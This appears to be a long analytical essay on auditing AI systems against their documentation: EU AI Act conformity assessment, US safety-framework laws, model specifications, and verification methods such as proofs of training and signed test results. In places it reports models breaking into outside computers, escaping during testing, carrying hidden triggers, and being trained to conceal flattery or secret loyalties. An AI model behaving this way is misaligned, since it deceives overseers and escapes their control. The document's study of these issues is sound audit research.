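The notified body can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property continue to apply. Annex VII does not mention source code.

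Article 74 of the Act, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police systems already on sale, full access to the documentation and data sets where their work requires it. They can also get the source code if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions, which another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, reproduces. The code must be necessary for assessing the system, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

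In Malta, the auditor's main job was to review the code, whereas an assessor under the EU Act has to try everything else before asking for it. The EU's order makes some sense for a learned model, since data and tests reveal more about its behaviour than source code does. It makes less sense for the ordinary software around the model, where an assessor could find a list sorted the wrong way round by reading one function. The rule also lets a reluctant provider contest a request for the code, since it can always suggest one more test.

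### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new assessment, even if it stays with the same deployer.

Malta's draft lacked a good way to handle models that keep learning. Under the EU Act, changes to such a model do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment.

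The triage provider could write that it will retrain the model every month on new records, and will release the new version only if its decisions match doctors' decisions for at least 90% of patients in each age group. It could then retrain for years without a new assessment. Suppose it later adds heart scans as an input, and accuracy for elderly patients falls to 75%. The provider did not plan this change, and the system may no longer meet the accuracy requirement, so the system would need a new assessment.

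This arrangement is sensible as long as the plan sets firm limits. A statement such as "accuracy may vary as the model adapts to local conditions" would cover almost any future model, and an assessor should reject it. Under Annex VII, the notified body can do so, and it also decides whether a later change needs a full assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider approves its own plan and decides whether it has followed that plan.

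AESIA blurs the line between planned and unplanned changes. Its example of a planned change involves a program for choosing which employees to promote. After two large customers complain that the program is slow, the provider updates some libraries and reorganises the software to run faster. The provider had not planned this at the first assessment, so the change belongs in the record of changes already made. The faster program may still comply, in which case it needs no new assessment. But a company that copied the example might think it can make any update count as planned by filling in a form afterwards.

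### Small firms and record keeping

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the European Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. The system still has to meet the same requirements, but a shorter description leaves an assessor with fewer claims to check. A small company's program can rank as many patients as a large company's, so the form will need much more detail on data and tests than on company procedures.

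Every provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale or into use, along with its quality management records, its declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body. Member states must arrange for the documents to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt. In one of AESIA's examples, a start-up leaves the access details for its backup with a notary for ten years. The required records do not include the training data or old versions of the model, so someone investigating an accident in the eighth year may find documentation for a model that no longer exists.

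### Start dates and missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements as the reasons.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could buy triage software in 2031 that has no technical documentation under the Act, if the provider sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. The regulation does not specify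 whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change, and for many systems the answer will determine whether they must comply.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them can presume its system meets the requirements they cover. They could give assessors a procedure and a number to use in place of a word like "appropriate". The standards bodies had not published them when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, and EU legislators were still citing the delay in July 2026.

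Without these standards, the provider must describe in detail how it met each requirement and list any other standards it used. An assessor then has to judge the provider's method as well as the result. Providers of biometric systems also lose the option of internal control. Manufacturers who could otherwise avoid outside assessment by following standards may do so only if the standards they apply, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, cover all the AI requirements. If the standards are late, more systems may need assessment by notified bodies at a time when few of these bodies are ready to take them.

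### The case for and against self-assessment

The shortage of assessors is probably the best argument for letting providers assess themselves. The drafters of the Act reasoned that existing certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of systems for hiring or public benefits, so they limited outside assessment, at least at first. Because of the shortage, the 2026 amendments temporarily let notified bodies for other products assess AI in those products, provided that the authorities have already checked their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If every hiring program also needed a certificate, either providers would face very long waits or unqualified people would start issuing certificates.

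A provider also has to pay for a notified body's work and may have to delay a launch while it waits, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. The provider knows its system better than an outside assessor does, and can open the model and the code without making a reasoned request. Outside assessors are not fully independent either. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

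A provider that has misunderstood its own system is likely to misunderstand it again during the assessment. If the doctors who labelled the training records underdiagnosed heart attacks in women, the test records probably contain the same mistake, and the model will score well on them. Someone else might ask where the labels came from. The provider's staff are less likely to ask, because they have already accepted the labels and have a launch date to meet.

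A provider under internal control also chooses the metrics, sets the minimum values, runs the tests and signs the result. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation later and impose fines, which should deter outright lying, but they need a reason to investigate. A patient who waits too long may complain, whereas a job applicant whom a program has rejected unfairly usually can't tell that the rejection was unfair. Many of the uses that the Act leaves to self-assessment resemble hiring in this way, so the authorities will hear least about the systems that no outsider has checked.

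The shortage of assessors justifies self-assessment for now, but it is a weak reason to make it permanent. The Act allows the Commission to transfer the assessment of any self-assessed use to notified bodies, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough assessors are available. The Commission will have little evidence of how well self-assessment works unless authorities regularly pick some self-assessed systems at random and repeat the providers' tests. The Act already gives authorities the access they need, and they do not have to wait for a complaint.

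## Documents that hold developers of general-purpose models to their word

The technical documentation for a high-risk system starts from its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model can draft a discharge letter, debug a website, translate a contract and rank emergency patients. Its developer can't state how often the model's urgency rankings match doctors' rankings in a particular hospital, and may not know that a hospital is using it. The developer can't list the permitted inputs either, since people can type whatever they like.

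The EU AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring a company that builds triage software on someone else's model to document that software, using information from the model's developer. But some dangers, such as a model helping people make weapons, don't depend on any one product. Developers make promises about these dangers in other documents, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Document | Typical statement | What can confirm or refute it |
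|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and model report | "We trained the model on these kinds of data, and it scored 40% on this test." | Training records, or a repeat of the test |
| Safety framework | "If a model becomes dangerously good at hacking, we will add safeguards before release." | Test results, the release date and proof that the safeguards were running |
| Behaviour specification | "The model does not change parts of a text that the user did not ask it to change." | The model's answers |

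### The EU's model documentation

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must record, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, its size and architecture, the training methods, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. The developer must give some of this information to authorities or to companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

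The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with these rules, turns Annex XI into a Model Documentation Form. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An official with access to the training records could check most of the form's entries. But the form records more about how the developer made the model than about what the model does, and an entry such as "general text generation" under intended tasks rules out almost nothing.

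The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For these models, Annex XI also requires developers to document their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The Code adds a safety framework and a model report. In the framework, the developer sets out which risks it would accept, how it will measure them and what safeguards it will use. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report that applies the framework to that model and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer promises in its framework to test for hacking ability before every release, but the report describes no such test, an official can see the omission without access to the model.

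The framework must also allocate responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An auditor can easily check that someone holds each role, but it is harder to check that these people have the staff, money, information and computing power the Code says they need.

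### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The revenue threshold is $500 million a year (Fortune, 2026). The law concerns catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists examples, including expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

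The developer sets most of its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can break the law by doing something that is legal for a competitor with a weaker framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Outsiders depend heavily on the developer's account of its own tests, so this ban may matter as much as the duty to publish. A developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

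New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and may not make false or materially misleading statements about it. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place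 before release.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

The two sides could agree on every fact about GPT-5.3-Codex and still disagree about whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI may have intended the clarified meaning all along, but when a developer clarifies a rule in the same week that it needs the clarification, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has changed the rule. Developers under the Common Criteria could similarly amend the security target when a product failed to match it. A regulator could keep AI developers from doing the same by making them define each threshold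 before they test a model against it.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that such cases form a pattern, in which companies set aside their commitments whenever these conflict with a release. The group is the accuser here, so its account needs some caution. But OpenAI's own concession about the wording is enough to show that the framework was a poor audit criterion on this point.

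### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to treat people and their requests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published current ones, according to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a collection of rules with different levels of authority. A user who asks for insults can override the default rule against abuse, but nobody can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, is about as long but less like a rulebook. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an OpenAI researcher compares the two and explains that Anthropic's title refers to what "constitutes" Claude, not to a legal constitution. An auditor will probably find it easier to write tests for ranked rules than for a description of character, though the description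 may help a model more in situations the rules don't cover.

A model can behave differently from its developer's published document without the developer having broken a promise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec is partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do. Training may lag behind the spec or teach the wrong behavior. Setting targets this way is reasonable for guiding engineers, but it makes the spec harder to enforce because readers can't tell which sentences the current models are already supposed to meet. OpenAI could fix this by marking those sentences.

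### Do models follow their specifications?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set a minimal requirement that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when the same model is the judge. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 generate 20 prompts for each, and collected answers from 16 models. Anthropic's model passed about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64% when each was judged by its own developer's model against that developer's document.

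The researchers picked prompts likely to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures are not failure rates in everyday use. The comparison between companies is also shaky, because Google's 64% was scored against a list of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Chan points out that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models, so Google may never have promised that these models would follow them.

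Some failures came from the wording of the specification. One statement in the Model Spec required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant, as would an auditor who applied the statement literally.

OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model should write one, because the developer's instruction has more authority. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using a short marking guide that people had checked. OpenAI counted an answer as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

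GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, complied 72% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking reached 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to changes it made to the Model Spec after training the older models. It also advises readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by importance.

GPT-5 Thinking was both the top scorer and the grader. If it misunderstands a clause when it answers, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades, although the marking guides should catch some of these errors. *SpecEval* offers some reassurance, since its scores barely changed when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of models from three companies.

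A bigger weakness is that OpenAI's published test has fewer than three conversations per clause, all of them simple and none designed to trick the model. If a model breaks a clause in one conversation out of a hundred, three conversations will miss the problem 97% of the time. The test also leaves out agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI says it tests agents internally, but outsiders can't check the results.

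### Contradictions and silences

A model can't obey a specification that contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by generating over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. The researchers had twelve models answer each request and measured how much the answers differed.

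Three models from different companies then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five answers to the same request were judged non-compliant in 1.1% of cases. Among requests on which the five models had disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could follow them. In one case, answering the request broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions.

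Elsewhere, the Model Spec gave too little guidance. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but all the answers passed.

The judges also often disagreed with each other. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it found no false statement in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. Both readings are defensible, and an auditor would have to choose one before calling the answer a violation.

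Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a contradiction in a specification. The disagreement may come from the models' training, and nobody will notice a contradiction that all models resolve in the same way. They therefore examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec, dividing it into 405 rules, grouping related rules with the same authority, and having Claude Opus 5 search each group for contradictions. To report one, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, show that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict.

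The search produced 13 candidate contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Simpler searches, which gave the model the whole document at once, produced 25 reports, none of which identified a real contradiction.

In one confirmed case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for another program to read. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, but another requires it to point out false premises. In a second case, a local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to disclose the omission, but the Model Spec requires disclosure. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and began discussing them internally.

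At least one of the five conflicts is doubtful. In it, a parent who has put a child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule says the model may be polite to avoid making certain worries worse, and another forbids flattery. But the first rule permits politeness without requiring it, so a model that declines to reassure the parent breaks neither rule.

Four or five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, and OpenAI can fix them by stating which rule takes precedence. Vagueness seems to be the bigger obstacle to an audit, since Zhang's judges disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of the answers. Specific examples in the specification would help both the model and the auditor.

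Chan wants developers to publish test results for every behaviour in their specifications, or explain why they have none, and to keep a public record of serious violations. He cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, which covers destructive actions but doesn't clearly test whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should. He also warns that developers might respond by making their specifications vaguer or dropping the behaviours that are hardest to achieve. Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to cover certain topics, as the EU does for high-risk systems.

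So far, such documents have only partly held developers of general-purpose models to their word. The Code of Practice requires developers to give their specifications to the EU's AI Office, but by Chan's reading, they probably have to document adherence only for behaviours connected with systemic risks. That duty probably doesn't cover a promise that the model will obey the law, for example.

### What the AI Office can demand

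The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model for testing, and it can order a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if the dialogues are not enough.

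The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

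OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. Officials had compared the documents with events and asked for more information. This does not necessarily mean that the documents were false, and the Office has not publicly accused either company of breaking its framework.

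Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Most duties apply to models on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the Act may therefore not cover a model that escapes during internal testing. However, a developer must tell the European Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so at least one duty starts before release. If this gap exists, a developer could run its most dangerous model internally for months without owing the EU a model report.

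The Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November, Uuk (2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials would probably learn more from testing the models directly than from another round of documents, but 36 people can examine only a few models thoroughly.

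## What checking a learned system against its document can prove

A regulator who relies on a design document is relying on a short argument:

1. Every system that matches the document satisfies the law.
2. This system matches the document.
3. Therefore this system satisfies the law.

The regulator has to establish the first step and the auditor the second. If both are true, the conclusion follows.

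The first step is harder to establish than it looks because it requires every system that matches the document to be lawful. An official who finds nothing illegal in the document has shown only that a lawful system could match it. If D is the set of all systems that match the document and L is the set of all systems that satisfy the law, the official needs to show that D ⊆ L, but has shown only that D and L overlap.

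Whatever the developer leaves out of the document makes D larger. Suppose the document for the triage software covers ranking, accuracy and security, but not what happens to patients' records afterwards. One version deletes them and another sends them to an insurer. Both versions match the document, so both pass the audit, although the second breaks data protection law.

A regulator can reduce this problem by listing topics that every document must cover, as the EU does in Annex IV, but this only helps with omissions the regulator foresaw. The regulator can also require the developer to state that the system has no functions other than those described. Software with an undisclosed function, such as sending records to an insurer, would then not match its document. But an auditor can check this statement only by starting from the code and working out what each part is for, which Malta's register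 did not require.

Developers sometimes hide such functions, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests, but they can also forget them. Ellul and colleagues cite the software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in less than an hour in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's servers still held a trading function it had stopped using in 2003. New software reused the switch that activated this function, and a technician had not updated one of the eight servers. If the firm had written a design document that summer, it would probably have left out a function it had not used for nine years.

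Even a complete document depends on somebody's reading of the law. In *Regulating Machine Learning by Design*, Almada (2023) points out that designers who build a legal requirement into software fix one interpretation of it in code. If the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, the developer might choose 92%. If a court later decided that 95% was appropriate, the system would still match its document, but the first step of the argument would be false. Almada also warns that designers may pursue a legal goal only as far as they can express it as a design requirement. A developer can set a limit on missed heart attacks, but there is no obvious number for a patient's dignity, so the document may omit it.

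### Code, data and behaviour

To establish the second step for a system with a learned model, an auditor can examine its code, its data and trained weights, or its behaviour.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Which inputs the software accepts, what it does with the model's answers, where it sends data, and whether it has undisclosed functions | What the model has learned |
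| Data and trained weights | Whose records the developer used, who labelled them, and whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested | How the model will treat most new cases |
| Behaviour | How often the system is right on a sample of cases | What it does in cases unlike the sample |

A code review can settle conclusively whether a developer has kept some promises. If the developer promises that a nurse can overrule any ranking, the auditor can find the function that lets her do so and check that nothing later reverses her decision. The auditor can also search for undisclosed functions, because every function in ordinary software must be in its code.

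A model's weights don't divide into functions the way code does. Someone can train a model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and no line of code will show it. An auditor can therefore confirm that the software around the model has no functions beyond those in the design document, but can't confirm this for the model itself.

Training data can reveal faults that neither the code nor a quick test would show. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites researchers who found child-abuse material in widely used data sets after earlier users had overlooked it. Data also help an auditor choose tests. For example, if the people who labelled the examples all came from one country, the auditor knows which biases to look for.

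Behavioural tests are the most direct evidence of how the system will treat patients, and they don't require anyone to understand the weights. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not anyone can explain how the system works.

A finite number of tests can't rule out failure. If 300 random tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and only for cases like those in the sample. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

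### Underspecification

An auditor can match the code, the training data and the test score to the document and still not know what system the developer built. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

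In one experiment, researchers trained several copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices a program makes during training. They all scored about the same on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

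A typical design document would describe all these copies equally well, since they share the same code, data and test score. The developer can make the description more specific by adding a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if any number in the file changes. The fingerprint identifies which copy to test, but not how that copy behaves. To describe its behavior, the document also needs results from conditions where copies are likely to differ, such as unfamiliar cameras or rare diseases.

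### Proving which data a model learned from

An auditor can't tell what data a model was trained on just by inspecting its final weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give a trusted auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

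The auditor can then use the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the checkpoint just after the model supposedly trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. The auditor can investigate by repeating a suspicious stretch of training and comparing the resulting weights with the developer's.

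The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole data set. This prevents the developer from working backwards from the finished model to a more respectable data set.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When the auditor sampled 1% of the data, the tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches of training. The tests detected simulated developers who joined two training runs together or skipped part of the data.

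Undisclosed data are harder to catch. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one stretch of training, the memorisation test didn't detect it, because an auditor can't look up texts that the developer never mentioned. But the weights had changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the stretch exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden triggers. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and which developers of general-purpose models now rely on heavily.

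Many developers would also refuse to hand over their data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets them keep both private, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that the developer carried out each training step as claimed, and proofs of a single property of the training or its result.

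Proofs of every training step would best match a document's account of how the developer built the model, but they are still too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi's experiment would take about six months.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a test result and leave out the training history. The developer first commits to a model by sending the auditor a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer returns the score with a proof that this model earned it. When the main operations were measured separately for a model with 13 billion parameters, they took 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor could verify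 a proof in less than half a second. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights.

This method could check a document's claim about the system's level of performance, but not a claim about where the data came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a design that would cover both. The developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about either with further proofs. ZkAudit still needs the expensive proof of training.

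### Results signed by hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. It can sign a statement about what it ran, which is a more efficient way to confirm some claims. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses such hardware to sign properties of data and models, including the proportion of women in the training data, the data set used to train a model, and the model's accuracy on a test.

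*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the people who use the model. The hardware signs a record linking a test result to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. This could prevent the confusion Patel found in Common Criteria evaluations, where nobody could connect a version number to the software.

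Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 on the prototype, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on newer graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary processing. Everyone involved must also trust the company that makes the hardware.

A signed accuracy of 94% proves that the model scored 94% on a file with a particular fingerprint. The signature is valid even if that file contains only healthy young patients. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside experts to establish that data are suitable, so somebody still has to examine the data.

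### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues call access "black-box" if the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and internal calculations and retrain the model. Many arrangements fall between these two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including its source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

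"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need to do more than query a system and see its outputs. A system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, and an auditor who sees only outputs can't study the model separately from the filters around it. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. Retraining the model can also reveal dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove.

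They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. Finding no trace in its internal calculations of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that it doesn't, provided the auditor's tools are good enough to find such a trace.

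Access to data and records seems even more important for checking a design document. An auditor can test a promised accuracy of 92% by running the system on patients' records, but can't use queries to check the developer's claim that two doctors labelled each training example.

While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about average performance, which an auditor can measure more easily by running the system. But a design document covers more than performance, and measuring performance won't reveal a forgotten function like Knight Capital's.

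*AuditBench* gives some support to the other side. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The guesses included a correct answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which another model wrote many different texts for the tested model to continue.

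Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than this. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one of these tools cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a better investigator might get more from white-box access. The best black-box tool also went beyond ordinary chat in a way that many companies don't offer to customers. None of the 13 set-ups gave the agent the training data, so the experiment is not evidence for or against outside-the-box access.

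Nobody in this debate suggests dropping behavioural tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because the test results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who has read every document but never run the system lacks this evidence.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies.

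| Level | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of queries, with some internal information | Gaps between documentation and practice |
| 2 | Months of partial access to systems, internal records and staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3 | Years of full access to models, data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

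Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. A level 1 audit would miss a mismatch between the system and its design document, which the document is supposed to help an auditor find. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and can catch a company that published only its favourable results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

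Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already see confidential records under contracts and rules that punish leaks. These precautions cost money, but they address most of the objection to deeper access.

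### The form of a checkable disclosure

An auditor can decide whether a system is "highly accurate" only if the developer has written a claim with four parts: a measure, a threshold, a population and conditions. Without such a claim, more access to the system does not help. Take a tool that flags urgent chest X-rays so that a radiologist sees them first. The developer could promise that the share of urgent scans the tool flags (the measure) is at least 92% (the threshold) for adults in every age group (the population), on listed scanners and with two radiologists deciding which scans are urgent (the conditions).

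If the document doesn't specify the patient population, the developer can test the tool on young patients, who may be easier to diagnose. If it doesn't specify the conditions, the developer can use the best scanner and count only obvious emergencies as urgent. A promise about ordinary code often has a threshold of "always" or "never".

The same form works for the main parts of a design document.

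| Part | Vague claim | Checkable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Supports radiologists in their work" | On every adult chest X-ray it accepts, the tool only changes the scan's place in the queue and never removes it |
| Techniques | "Uses advanced deep learning" | Every installed copy uses the model with the listed fingerprint and flags all scans that score above 0.30 |
| Data | "Trained on diverse, high-quality scans" | At least 8% of the 200,000 training scans came from patients over 80, and two radiologists labelled each scan |
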